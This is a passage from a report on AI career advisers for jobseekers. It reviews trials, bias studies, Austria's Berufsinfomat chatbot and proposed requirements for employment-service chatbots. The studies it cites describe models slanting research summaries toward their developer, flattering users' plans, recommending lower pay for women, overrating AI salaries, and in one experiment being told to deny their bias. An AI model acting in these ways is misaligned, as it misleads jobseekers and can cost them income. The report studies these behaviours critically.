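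In the national sample, people who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans, and more doubtful about them, than people who used the form. They had also explored their choices in less depth and felt less sense of purpose in life. The differences were all small. Daily surveys suggested that the exercises helped people in both groups, so the agent may have helped less than the form. But everyone in the trial did exercises, so it doesn't show that the agent left people worse off than no help at all.

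The result could count against career chatbots. The exercises were meant to help people commit to a path, and the agent did this less well than a form that costs almost nothing. Soh and colleagues suggest that writing alone gives people a stronger sense that their decisions are their own. Nepal and colleagues later audited the agent's transcripts.

But doubt can also be useful, for example to someone set on a shrinking trade. People who had used the agent were more flexible about their careers, and a month later they had explored a wider range of options. Their lower sense of purpose is harder to see as a benefit. Finding out whether the doubt helped or hurt would require later employment records, and the answer may differ between a student and someone who needs income soon.

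Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, asked 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to set three career goals for the coming month. One group had no help. A second had to spend at least 20 minutes answering five written questions about their work and priorities. The third talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI career coach that ran on Claude. Two weeks later, participants rated their own progress on a scale from 1 to 7.

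| | Average progress |
|---|---|
| AI coach | 3.45 |
| Written questions | 3.34 |
| No help | 3.02 |

After two weeks, people who used the coach reported significantly more progress than people who got no help. They reported only a little more than people who spent 20 minutes answering written questions, and that difference was not significant. The coach did lead people to set much more specific goals, and they liked it more at the time.

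The title of the study credits "social accountability", the feeling of having to answer to someone for your progress. People who talked to the coach felt this more strongly than those who answered the questions, and people who felt it more reported more progress. But this feeling did not significantly explain the coach's advantage over no help. It could also have affected how people rated their progress, because someone who feels answerable to a coach may be reluctant to admit having done nothing. Progress that someone else could verify, such as an application sent or a course booked, would be better evidence.

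The analysis also included only 323 of the 517 people, because the others failed attention checks or did not return, and none of the participants was a typical unemployed jobseeker. An employed person may enjoy feeling answerable to a friendly coach, but benefit claimants already answer to a caseworker, and feeling answerable to a coach as well could be unwelcome or add nothing.

The two trials together suggest that anyone testing a public chatbot should compare it with a good written exercise as well as with no help. Otherwise they may credit the chatbot with benefits that come from sitting down for 20 minutes to think about work.

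### A chatbot trial that will measure jobs

A trial in Kenya will measure employment directly. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026) describes the plan, which randomly assigns about 4,000 young jobseekers to four equal groups. One group gets a human mentor from the same coastal communities, one gets an AI tool called Compass, one gets both, and the control group gets no extra guidance. Compass asks people about their preferences and skills, including those from informal work, and recommends jobs and career paths that reflect their answers as well as local demand.

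Half of those who use Compass get only a recommendation, while the other half also have a separate AI conversation about acting on it, with planning, encouragement and follow-through. The mentors don't know who has had the extra conversation, so they can't adjust their help to make up for it. If the extra conversation improves results, it will be because of what it adds to the recommendation, which would help to explain whether advice works by giving people information or by getting them to act on it.

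Baier will measure employment and earnings six to nine months later. She will also judge each person's job by the preferences they stated before the trial, so that not just any job counts as a success. If the extra conversation makes people act quickly but they then regret the choice and leave, that would suggest it had persuaded rather than informed them. The trial will also compare the AI tool with human mentors at the same cost. The tool could help each person less than a mentor does and still do more good overall if it reaches many more people.

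The guidance ran from June to September 2026, and the trial is due to end on 31 July 2027. The trial can reliably detect an overall effect of about 0.1 standard deviations. For employment alone, that would be roughly 5 percentage points if half of the control group had work. If the effect of AI advice in Kenya were as small as that of the French motivational message, the trial would probably not detect it. Results from young Kenyans who do a lot of informal work may also not apply to a 55-year-old claimant in Britain.

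### Take-up

About half of the participants in the Swiss trial never clicked on a vacancy on the site, so the average result covers both people who used the recommendations and many who hardly looked at them.

Trials need many more participants when take-up is low. Suppose a tool raises employment from 50% to 53% among its users. If everyone in the treatment group used it, a trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the offer raised use by only 27 percentage points, as with Bob Emploi, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.8 points and the trial would need about 60,000 people in each. A pilot with a few thousand jobseekers and modest take-up could therefore miss a real effect.

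The Bob Emploi trial was large enough to allow for low take-up, so low take-up does not explain why the site failed. Getting more of the same kind of people to use it would probably not have changed the result.

The trials also covered only people who responded to an invitation. About one in seven of those invited joined the Swiss trial, and a similar share qualified for the French trial of motivational messages. Participants in the Swiss trial had to have completed upper-secondary education and know enough German or English. These conditions make a trial easier to run but exclude many of the people least able to find or check advice on their own. The results may therefore overstate the benefit to vulnerable jobseekers, or understate it if those who did not respond had more to gain.

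### Fit to the person's problem

The more encouraging results come from advice that addressed what was holding people back, such as searching too narrowly (Edinburgh), having an unsuitable previous job (Zurich) or searching too little (France). Bob Emploi offered everyone general coaching and did not measurably help any group.

This pattern is plausible but uncertain, because much of the evidence for it comes from comparisons within small groups. In the French trial, the motivational message raised employment by 2.9 points among people who had been searching for less than ten hours a week and by 0.7 points among the rest, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

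The Edinburgh and French results also seem to conflict on who responds to suggestions of other occupations. Among French optimists, the extra applications came from people who already thought they had a fair chance outside their preferred occupation. Those who saw few chances elsewhere hardly responded, and the message did little to change their minds. Both results could be right if the narrow searchers in Edinburgh knew they had other options but had not got round to trying them. In that case, a list of occupations works mainly as a reminder. Someone convinced that no office would hire a former warehouse worker may need evidence that offices do, or help with a first application.

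### Crowding into the same vacancies

Advice that helps one jobseeker may help much less if thousands receive it. Suppose a supermarket closes and its cashiers register as unemployed in the same week. A program that ranks vacancies separately for each cashier may put the same receptionist job at the top of every list. If the job has 17 applicants, each has about a 6% chance of getting it. If 50 cashiers also apply, the chance falls to about 1.5%, and the program's prediction is wrong because people followed its advice.

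The French suggestions of other occupations had this weakness because they depended on the job a person wanted, so people who wanted the same job would have seen much the same four alternatives. This mattered little in an experiment spread across France, but it could matter a great deal if the service sent the suggestions to everyone. A chatbot that recommends care work to most people leaving retail would create the same problem.

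Bied and colleagues did not include crowding in their model, but they warn that large-scale recommendations could cause it, citing a Danish trial of online advice by Altmann and colleagues among other work. One solution is to limit how often the program can recommend each vacancy and spread applicants across similar ones. Some people would then see a job that suits them slightly less well but has far fewer applicants.

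Crowding is unlikely to explain why Bob Emploi failed, since the site gave coaching and did not lead people to consider a wider range of occupations. It is more of a concern for the tools that seem to work. The French motivational message produced its 2.2-point gain when only about 6,800 people were offered it, and they were competing with everyone else looking for work. If every discouraged jobseeker in France searched for an extra hour a week, some of the gain would probably disappear. To find out how much, a service would have to vary the share of people it advises between areas, as the earlier French trial of intensive counselling did.

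## How can a chatbot's career advice mislead?

Advice that makes no difference on average may still have helped some jobseekers and harmed others. To find out how a chatbot could harm someone, researchers often ask it the same question thousands of times, changing one detail that should not matter, and compare the answers. Such tests have found current models favouring their own developer, overrating careers in AI and telling women to ask for less money than men. But the tests measure what a chatbot writes, not what people do with it, so they can't show how many jobseekers end up worse off.

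### Favouring the developer

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a question from an engineer who has an interesting job and an offer from another company. The new job pays slightly more and involves leading a small team, but is much less interesting. The engineer asks only for research papers on whether interesting work matters, with two-sentence summaries. Betley and colleagues took the two employers' names from a list of four AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and put the question to each model 1,200 times. The names should not affect which papers are relevant.

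When summarising research for an engineer deciding whether to change jobs, every one of Anthropic's Claude models in the test made the research look more favourable to leaving when Anthropic was offering the job than when the engineer already worked there. Another model rated each summary from 0, a clear argument for staying, to 100, a clear argument for leaving. Betley and colleagues found much the same pattern when a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years.

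| Developer of the model | Choice and summary of papers | Estimated chance of a crash when the user might invest in the developer, compared with other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Favoured Anthropic | 2 to 7 points lower |
| OpenAI | No bias | No clear difference |
| Google | Slightly against Google | About 1 point higher |

One paper, for example, argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more satisfying one, which helps the case for leaving. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when Anthropic was making the offer and in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to leaving in the first case, with an average rating of 60 instead of 53. Even if each summary were defensible on its own, the engineer would still get a slanted reading list.

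Most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of answers, but Fable 5 mentioned a conflict of interest in about 55% of answers when Anthropic was making the offer. However, readers can't tell from such a warning which papers are missing.

Betley and colleagues advise against using these results to rank models. They developed most of their tests on Claude, which probably makes Claude look worse than its rivals, and a model with no preference for its developer has no such preference to conceal in this test. Other models showed the problem too. When the researchers asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities, GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to choose the one they had rated more highly in a separate conversation.

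A chatbot biased towards retraining over taking the first available job could slant its evidence in the same way as one biased towards a particular employer, such as Anthropic or Google. A careful jobseeker might check every reference, find them all genuine and still not know what the chatbot had left out.

### Overrating careers in AI

Models also seem to favour AI as a field. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to list the five best career paths, professions and similar options at the moment. AI appeared in 61% of the lists. It is hard to say what the right figure would be, and asking for the best options at the moment may encourage fashionable answers.

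Salaries provide a firmer test because the researchers could compare the models' estimates with official records. They used 2,004 American visa applications for skilled workers, half of them for AI jobs, and matched each AI job with a non-AI job in the same occupation, industry, state and year and at the same wage level. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. All 11 models erred in the same direction. The gap between the two groups was 4.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 7.4 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 8.0 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

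The researchers then changed only the job title. An AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in this comparison actually paid only 2.7% more than their matches. An error of that size could easily change someone's mind about a course. For someone who earns $60,000 and is considering a $6,000 course that leads to an AI version of the same job, a 10% raise would repay the fee in about a year before tax, while a 2.7% raise would take almost four years.

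These were professional jobs, and the models had to answer without searching the web and with little or no reasoning beforehand. A public adviser that looked up current wages might do much better, but one that relied on the model's general knowledge could send people on courses that don't pay for themselves.

### Different advice for women and men

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested whether models give women and men different advice on negotiating a job offer. In the larger of two experiments, they asked four models 80,000 questions about candidates with the same qualifications and experience. Only the first name and pronouns showed whether the candidate was a man or a woman.

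All four models recommended higher salaries for men than for women. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. The models also gave men a wider negotiating range. Sonnet's range was about $60,600 wide for men and $53,700 wide for women.

The models also gave women and men different advice about what else to ask for. When Born and colleagues had them rank 25 possible terms of employment, they gave higher priority to remote work, parental leave and flexible hours for women, and to company shares, relocation help and severance pay for men. In the smaller experiment, which used open questions, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women and 89% of mentions of working with clients were in advice to men. No candidate had mentioned children. The pattern closely matched how 500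 American adults rated the terms when asked which they associated with a caregiver or a breadwinner.

Even an accurate forecast that employers will pay a woman less is no reason to advise her to ask for less. Someone might still defend the lower salaries for women as realistic, much as Austria's AMS defended its model's coefficient for women. The different priorities are harder to judge, because a mother may want flexible hours. But a father may want them too, and the models' advice assumed a preference that the user had not been asked about.

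The candidates were managers and consultants aged 35 or 45 with stereotypically white names, so the results may not apply to a cleaner or a recent migrant. The $15,915 gap may not exist in the British government's AI work assistant. That assistant also runs on Claude, but it may use a different version and has its own instructions.

Models can show the opposite bias when they assess job applicants. Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which models favoured women and Black candidates. A model could therefore pass a test for bias against women in hiring and still advise women to ask for lower pay.

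The organisation that runs a chatbot can add bias through the hidden instructions it gives the model. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment on student writing in which a chatbot was instructed to suggest stereotypically male jobs to men and stereotypically female jobs to women, and to deny being biased if asked. An employment service is unlikely to do this on purpose, but a chatbot's denial is still poor evidence that it is unbiased.

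### Austria's Berufsinfomat

AMS had this problem with its own careers chatbot, Berufsinfomat, which it launched in January 2024, a few years after the data protection authority stopped its profiling model. The chatbot combined ChatGPT with the agency's own information and could answer questions about training, pay, careers and visas in many languages, with links to its sources, according to The Local's *Austria launches new chatbot to help job seekers* (2024). By May, people had asked it 210,000 questions in 80 languages, according to slides in Erasmus+'s *Erfahrungen Workshop KI in der BBB* (2024). About 27,000 were not in German, which suggests the chatbot reached people who would have struggled with the agency's German-language databases.

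Critics soon found stereotypes in the chatbot's answers. Prietl (2024), in *Hat Künstliche Intelligenz ein Geschlecht?*, describes an example from the Austrian news site Futurezone. The chatbot suggested fields including health care and creative work to an invented 25-year-old woman with the school-leaving certificate that qualifies people for university. It suggested technical and commercial jobs to a man of the same age with the same certificate. One pair of answers is weak evidence, since a chatbot may answer differently the next time, but AMS accepted that there was a problem.

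Thomas Mader, who heads AMS's work on careers information and research, explained what had gone wrong in an interview that AMS published in June 2026. AMS had designed the chatbot to answer mainly from the agency's databases of occupations and courses, but could not completely stop it from using ChatGPT's general knowledge. That knowledge included stereotypes, and not only about gender. Good sources may do little to prevent this kind of bias, because even with accurate descriptions of what a nurse and an electrician do, the model still has to choose which of them to suggest.

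AMS began working to correct the biased answers after users complained, according to OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024). Mader said its staff meet every month to review the content, and that they analyse users' negative feedback without using AI. These steps are sensible, but AMS does not seem to have published a test of how much they reduced the bias. Users are much more likely to report a broken link than a stereotype, because a woman who gets a list of caring jobs can't see the list a man would have got.

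### Wrong answers about benefits and courses

AMS decided from the start not to use AI for information about the law or benefits. Britain's AI work assistant doesn't advise on benefits either, but GOV.UK Chat answers questions about them. Mader warned that an AI tool can give a wrong answer that doesn't look wrong at first. A wrong answer about someone's income can be expensive.

For example, a chatbot might confuse an old rule with a current one. Under Jobseeker's Allowance, an older British benefit, people generally lost their entitlement if they worked 16 hours or more a week. Universal Credit has no such limit. For a claimant with no children and no health condition that limits their work, it falls by 55p for each pound of take-home pay:

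gain from working = take-home pay − 0.55 × take-home pay

If such a claimant takes a 20-hour job with take-home pay of £800 a month, her benefit will fall by £440 and she will be £360 better off. If a chatbot tells her that working more than 16 hours will end her benefit, she may turn the job down and miss out on the extra £360 a month. Refusing the job could also lead to a sanction.

An accurate answer can still cost someone money because of what it omits. A claimant might ask which college courses would qualify him as an electrician, and get an accurate list that includes a full-time course. Full-time students usually can't claim Universal Credit. If the chatbot doesn't mention this, he may enrol and then find he has no income. A human adviser could make the same mistake, but a jobcentre adviser would probably think of benefits when a claimant asked about full-time study.

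Errors can also go unnoticed for months. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she need not report her partner moving in, her payments may continue unchanged until the department finds out and asks her to repay money she has already spent on rent and food.

It is unclear how often current chatbots make such mistakes. The method that revealed the pay gap would not necessarily find them, because a chatbot could give men and women the same wrong answer. In a national service, even a low error rate would affect many people. An error rate of 1% in the GOV.UK Chat pilots, for example, would have meant about 260 wrong answers. A wrong answer about someone's rent could do more harm than one about opening hours.

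Under the British government's terms for its work assistant, users bear the risk and must check anything important. They can do this only if they suspect that something is wrong or check everything. People who could easily find and understand the official rules would have had less reason to ask a chatbot.

### Agreeing too readily

A chatbot may judge a plan more favourably because the user seems to like it, which researchers call sycophancy. Unlike bias towards a developer, sycophancy pulls the answer towards what the user already thinks. Born and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models tend to affirm users' stated beliefs and preferences. Trabelsi and colleagues say this is probably because developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, which favours answers that seem agreeable or ambitious.

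A chatbot's encouragement could do most harm to people who misjudge their chances, like the optimists in the French trial of motivational messages. Suppose a bank clerk who has lost his job tells a chatbot that he plans to apply only for management jobs because he is sure to get one soon. If the chatbot praises his ambition and helps him polish his applications, he may spend his savings before he tries anything else.

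A chatbot's agreement is also a problem for discouraged people, although their estimates may be quite accurate, as the French pessimists' were. A chatbot could correctly have agreed with them about their odds, but it would have been wrong to agree that searching harder had little point. The motivational message helped some of them find work, so politely disagreeing with a discouraged person can help.

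The danger is greatest when users describe their own abilities, because the chatbot usually has no other information about them. A woman who writes that she is "no good with people" may get a list of solitary jobs, although a caseworker might have noticed after half an hour with her that she was easy to talk to. A man who overrates his English may get help applying for jobs he could not do. The chatbot would have said nothing false in either case, and both users would probably find the conversation helpful.

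In the American trial of career exercises, the chatbot left young adults slightly more doubtful about their plans than the form did, which is some evidence that chatbots don't simply confirm what people already think. But that chatbot was guiding them through set exercises. When someone asks a general chatbot to improve an application, nothing in the request prompts it to question whether they should apply.

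### Better letters but no more interviews

A chatbot's help with applications can mislead people by improving the parts that matter least. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran an experiment in spring 2024 in which 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5, and the others had no access to AI. Two recruiters from the company graded each application without knowing whether the student had used ChatGPT.

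The letters from the ChatGPT group scored 0.22 standard deviations higher overall, a result of borderline significance, and contained almost 40% fewer language errors. But the recruiters were not clearly more likely to want to interview those students. ChatGPT had mostly improved the opening and closing paragraphs, while the recruiters cared more about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the writing. ChatGPT corrected mistakes but also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

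The experiment had only 137 students, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on interviews. It also used ChatGPT 3.5, which was much weaker than current models. Newer models may write more convincingly about motivation, but no chatbot can know why someone wants the job unless they explain it. An applicant who sees her rough draft turned into a fluent letter may reasonably think her chances have improved a lot, even though the recruiter still can't tell why she applied.

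In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues showed some of the letters to 401 recruiters, who could not tell which ones ChatGPT had helped to write. When told, the recruiters gave higher ratings to strong letters written without AI and were more likely to want to interview those applicants. Advice to use a chatbot may therefore be worse for a good writer than for a poor one, particularly if the employer asks applicants whether they used AI.

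### When software reads the application

Abbas Nejad and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to grade the letters, and it gave higher marks to those it had helped write. Employers increasingly use AI to screen applicants, so this could affect who gets an interview.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, used newer models to study the problem. They took ten real job adverts and 50 real CVs for each, and had each of 11 models write a cover letter for every applicant. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Since each applicant had 11 letters, the researchers could see how much the score depended on the model that wrote the letter.

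When the screening models were given only the letter, they scored letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above average and letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, 0.53 points below. The differences shrank when the screening models were also given the CV, and the advantage of the best letter-writing model fell to 0.12 points. Some models also favoured their own letters. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own.

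These differences are small, but they could decide who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 applicants for each job by CV and then added letters. When everyone used the same model, random variation in the scores pushed about two of the 25 stronger applicants out of the top 25. In the worst case, where the stronger applicants used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, about two more fell out.

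A chatbot's advice on which tool to use could therefore affect someone's chances, but it is unlikely to be reliable. The best choice depends on which model the employer uses and whether that model also processes the CV, and applicants rarely know either. Letters by GPT-4o-mini came second when the screeners had only the letter, but scored slightly below average when they also had the CV. A chatbot might also recommend its own developer's product, although Betley and colleagues did not test that.

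Closely matching the job advert raised a letter's score from the screening models the most, and readable writing raised it too. Together, the 20 or so text features that Pagan and colleagues measured, including length, vocabulary and tone, accounted for the scores almost as well as knowing which model had written the letter. A jobseeker with a weaker tool could probably make up some of the difference by asking for simpler sentences and addressing the employer's requirements directly.

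Pagan and colleagues argue that the bias hurts poorer applicants, who can't pay for the best models and have to run a small one on their own computer. That seems doubtful, because someone without money is more likely to use a popular chatbot's free version than to install a model on a laptop. People who don't use AI at all may be at a greater disadvantage. Pagan and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues in which screening models chose CVs they had written over human-written equivalents 67% to 82% of the time.

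The researchers themselves matched the CVs with the jobs, so none of the applicants had chosen to apply, and no human recruiter checked the results. Real shortlists may also depend on requirements, such as a driving licence, that a cover letter cannot change.

### Errors without a score

A chatbot's errors are harder to audit than those of a profiling model, which gives each jobseeker one score that can be compared with what happened later. A chatbot's conversations all differ, and a single answer may not reveal an error. In the pay experiment, the largest gap between the salaries any model recommended for men and for women was 0.56 standard deviations. If the recommended salaries followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer for a man would be higher than one for a woman only about 65% of the time. A brother and sister who compared their answers could therefore easily conclude that the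 chatbot was fair, or even that it favoured her.

Later events may not expose a mistake in a chatbot's advice. Suppose it advises a woman to ask for $90,000 when it would have told a man to ask for $100,000. If the employer agrees at once, the advice will seem to have worked. By contrast, if a model predicts that someone will stay unemployed and she finds work within a month, the error is clear.

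Advice is also hard to complain about. A jobseeker in Poland's third profile knew she couldn't get a course, even if she didn't know why. Someone whose chatbot never mentioned a course has nothing to appeal against, and she formally made every decision herself. The British government keeps only anonymised records of conversations with its work assistant, so a claimant who acted on bad advice may be unable to show what the assistant told her unless she saved the answer.

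Chatbots have some advantages over profiles. A user can correct a wrong assumption by explaining that he has no children or can't do heavy lifting, whereas Polish jobseekers could not see which boxes the counsellor had ticked. Outsiders can also test a public chatbot without anyone's permission. Obtaining the Polish scoring formula took a lawsuit, but anyone could ask Berufsinfomat the same question as a man and as a woman and compare the answers.

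Asking a second chatbot would help with only some of these errors. The OpenAI and Google models did not share Claude's preference for Anthropic, so someone with an offer from Anthropic could ask one of them. But all four models in the pay experiment recommended lower pay for women, and all 11 models in the salary test overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for other jobs. A jobseeker who consulted several of them would probably get the same wrong answer each time and become more confident in it.

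## What should an AI adviser to jobseekers be required to do?

A careers chatbot run by an employment service serves several parties. The jobseeker wants a suitable job, the service wants people off benefits quickly, and the developer wants people to keep using its model. These aims often coincide, because all three benefit when someone finds a job and stays in it. When they conflict, it is better to decide openly whose aim comes first than to leave that to the chatbot's hidden instructions.

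### Where the interests diverge

Suppose a claimant can start a cleaning job now for £1,300 a month, or first take a three-month part-time course that might lead to a job paying £1,700. During the course he would live on £400 a month in benefits. Over two years, the cleaning job would bring in £31,200. The course would bring in £36,900 if he got the better job, or £28,500 if he had to take the cleaning job after all. On average he gains from the course if his chance of getting the better job is above about one in three:

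break-even chance = (31,200 − 28,500) / (36,900 − 28,500) = 0.32

A service that counts how many people leave benefits within three months would record the cleaning job as a success and the course as a failure, even if the course were certain to lead to the better job. If the service instructed its chatbot to raise that count, the chatbot would recommend cleaning. Even without chatbots, bonuses for employment results had put Polish job centres under this kind of pressure.

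The developer's interest is harder to see. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on its site. Even so, a model's answers can include phrases that keep people chatting. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated one model in March 2026 to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". For a jobseeker, another 20 minutes of chatting might be less useful than phoning an employer.

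A developer also gains if a government comes to depend on it. Anthropic says its engineers will work alongside British civil servants so that the government can eventually maintain the GOV.UK assistant by itself. That would be a safeguard, although the assistant would presumably still run on Anthropic's model.

### A refused job and a possible sanction

Suppose a mother asks an employment service's chatbot for help finding work and mentions that she turned down an evening warehouse job because her son's nursery closes at six. She may not realise that telling the agency this could cost her money, because Universal Credit claimants who refuse a job without good reason can face a sanction. Childcare can be a good reason, but an official decides whether it is one in her case.

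What the chatbot should do next depends on whom it serves:

| | Loyal adviser | Agency's agent | Neutral information service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she gives details | Warns her who can read the conversation | Asks why she refused | Asks nothing |
| About the refusal | Explains that childcare may be a good reason and that the nursery's hours are useful evidence | Records her reasons for the official who will decide | Links to the rules on refusing work |
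| About her next step | Looks for daytime jobs and suggests an independent benefits adviser | Urges her to take the job if it is still open | Lists vacancies and childcare providers |

If she really refused because she disliked the manager, the loyal adviser should not help her invent a childcare problem. But she is entitled to know how the rules apply to her. *A1.4 Guidance relationship*, a description of the skills careers professionals need, says they should make sure clients know their legal rights and responsibilities.

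There is also a case for an AI that acts for the agency. Taxpayers fund the benefit, parliament attached conditions to it, and other claimants take jobs they dislike. The agency may enforce those conditions, but it shouldn't do so through something it calls an adviser, because people confide in advisers.

Neutral information, though it seems the safest option, leaves her to find the relevant rule, understand it and see that it applies to her. Britain's AI work assistant avoids wrong answers about benefits by not discussing them. But if a chatbot gave this mother only a list of vacancies, she could leave without knowing that her benefit was at risk. At a minimum, the chatbot should warn her that refusing work can affect her payments, and put her in touch with a person who can help.

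### What the professional codes would require

Careers advisers have long dealt with divided loyalties. The code of ethics of the National Career Development Association in the United States (NCDA, 2024) makes the client's welfare an adviser's primary responsibility. When someone else has ordered a client to attend, the adviser must explain at the start what information will be shared and with whom. The client can then refuse, after discussing the possible consequences. Under this rule, the mother would have known who would receive her information before she mentioned the nursery.

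The NCDA also forbids advisers to counsel people they are evaluating for legal proceedings. This rule applies to sanctions only by analogy, but the analogy is close because the mother can't speak freely to someone who is gathering evidence about her.

If an adviser's employer has policies that harm clients and won't change them, NCDA expects the adviser to go further, which can mean resigning. A chatbot can't resign, so this duty has to fall on the staff who design and supervise it. The International Association for Educational and Vocational Guidance (IAEVG, 2025) also expects its members to challenge policies that limit clients' opportunities, and they must disclose dual roles and let clients decline the use of AI. In Norway, HK-dir's *The code of ethics* requires advisers to recognise their limits and tell clients about other services, which for this mother would include benefits advice.

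Unlike these codes, which are written for people, the International Coaching Federation's *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024) applies directly to software. Before any coaching starts, the system must make clear that it isn't human, state its limits and ask the client to opt in. Many of the standards have a basic and an advanced level, which can differ greatly. At the basic level, a provider only has to give instructions for finding a human coach, while at the advanced level it must offer a way to book or reach one. Only the advanced level requires a public account of everyone who may see the client's data.

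The ICF standards are a useful checklist, but they guarantee little, because providers can certify their own products and choose which standards to meet, and AI coaching developers helped write the standards. One standard could do harm in an employment service because it requires the system to assess the client's emotional state periodically, where the law allows. Those assessments may help an executive who has hired a coach, but an agency that can stop someone's income should not build up a record of that person's moods.

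### What the developers leave to the agency

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks whose instructions a model should follow, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the organisation that builds a service on the model, and then the user's. If an employment service told its chatbot not to discuss sanctions, that instruction would normally override the mother's question.

OpenAI gives these organisations wide latitude because it trusts that those that restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. That reasoning is sound for a recipe app or an online shop, but not for an employment service, because a claimant who dislikes the chatbot can't take her claim to a competitor.

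OpenAI rules out using its models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy, and a model may object to requests that go against the user's interests. But truthfulness and objectivity are defaults, which explicit instructions can override. OpenAI's promise never to compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions covers products such as ChatGPT, so it would not cover a chatbot that an agency built.

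Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets an organisation narrow what the model does but not turn it against its users. By default, Claude should tell people what it can't help with so that they can seek help elsewhere. An assistant built on Claude could therefore decline to discuss sanctions, but it should say that it is declining.

These rules govern how a model behaves during the conversation. OpenAI, for instance, doesn't want its models to enforce the law on their own initiative, so a model should not decide by itself to report the mother. An agency could still pass the transcript to the official who decides on sanctions, and only the agency can rule that out.

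An AI adviser's chat records should not be used for benefit claims, and DWP has already promised this for Work Hub. This rule would hold chatbots to a higher standard than work coaches, who both advise claimants and check on them. The higher standard is justified because a chatbot can feel private while recording everything, whereas claimants know what a work coach's job is, and a coach doesn't keep every word.

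A better objection is that separation could hurt the mother, because the official would not learn her good reason for refusing the job either. The chatbot could solve this by drafting a short statement about the nursery's hours for her to correct and send herself. *Get Better Results for Jobseekers With Generative AI* (Eggers, Everett and Hsieh, 2025) describes a careers coach who similarly shows a client anonymised text and gets her approval before entering it into an AI tool.

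### Seven requirements and their support

The codes and the evidence on profiling and job-search advice suggest seven requirements. No trial seems to have tested any of them directly, and their support varies:

| Requirement | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| Disclose who runs the adviser and who can see the conversation | Ethical argument, and analogy with profiling in Poland |
| Ask about constraints before recommending anything | Trials of job-search advice, indirectly |
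| State uncertainty about job prospects | Analogy with profiling |
| Give equal advice to equally placed people | Ethical argument, with tests of chatbots showing the need |
| Never invent qualifications | Ethical argument |
| Send questions about benefits and sanctions to a checked source or a person | Analogy with automated benefit decisions |
| Keep use voluntary | Ethical argument, with some trial evidence against |

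An AI adviser should **disclose** how it will use a jobseeker's answers before it asks the first question, in two or three plain sentences. A linked privacy policy is not enough for someone with weak reading skills. In Poland, people answered honestly without knowing that their answers could count against them. Disclosure should also cover money. The NCDA bars advisers from taking commissions for referrals, and an AI adviser that recommends courses should take nothing from the colleges that run them.

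Constraints include working hours, childcare, travel, health and how soon the person needs to be paid. One question about hours would have ruled out the warehouse job. In the trials, advice seemed to work best when it dealt with what was holding people back. This is only suggestive evidence for asking about constraints, because the trials varied the advice and not the questions that came before it. Long questionnaires would drive people away, so the adviser should begin with constraints that could rule out a job.

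**Equal advice** means that two people with the same skills, experience, constraints and wishes should get the same advice, whatever their name or sex. A father and a mother who both have to leave work at three should see the same jobs. A mother who has said nothing about her hours should not get a list of part-time work. An adviser may still discuss discrimination, and an agency may still offer extra help to a disadvantaged group, as German law encourages, if it does so openly.

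**Invented qualifications** are a risk when a chatbot improves a CV. Few chatbots would add a false degree, but they can easily turn "helped on the till" into "managed cash operations". JobHelp's *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your Job Search*, the British government's advice to jobseekers, makes applicants responsible for checking that everything is accurate and true. That is fair, but the people who most need help with a CV may be the least likely to notice an exaggeration. The adviser should therefore use only facts the person has supplied and ask when it needs more, for example whether they also cashed up at the end of the day.

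Answers about benefits and sanctions should come from a checked source or a person, because a convincing mistake can leave someone unable to pay the rent. Australia's unlawful cancellations show how badly an automatic process can go wrong when nobody considers a claimant's circumstances, although no chatbot was involved. For a general question, the adviser could show the official text with its date. For a question about a particular refusal, it should hand over to a person who can respond before any deadline passes. Similar caution makes sense for courses. Eggers and colleagues warn that AI tools can make up training programmes, and advise coaches to check every link and confirm in the course catalogue that the course exists. A public adviser could do this automatically by recommending only courses in a current official listing.

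**Voluntary use** is the requirement most open to challenge. The letters in Kentucky showed that compulsion can change behaviour, but they only tested the threat of a meeting. Forcing people to use a chatbot would create a new reason to sanction them, though its help hasn't yet been shown to get anyone a job. NCDA requires advisers to describe methods without an established basis as "unproven" or "developing", and it would be hard to justify punishing someone for declining such a method.

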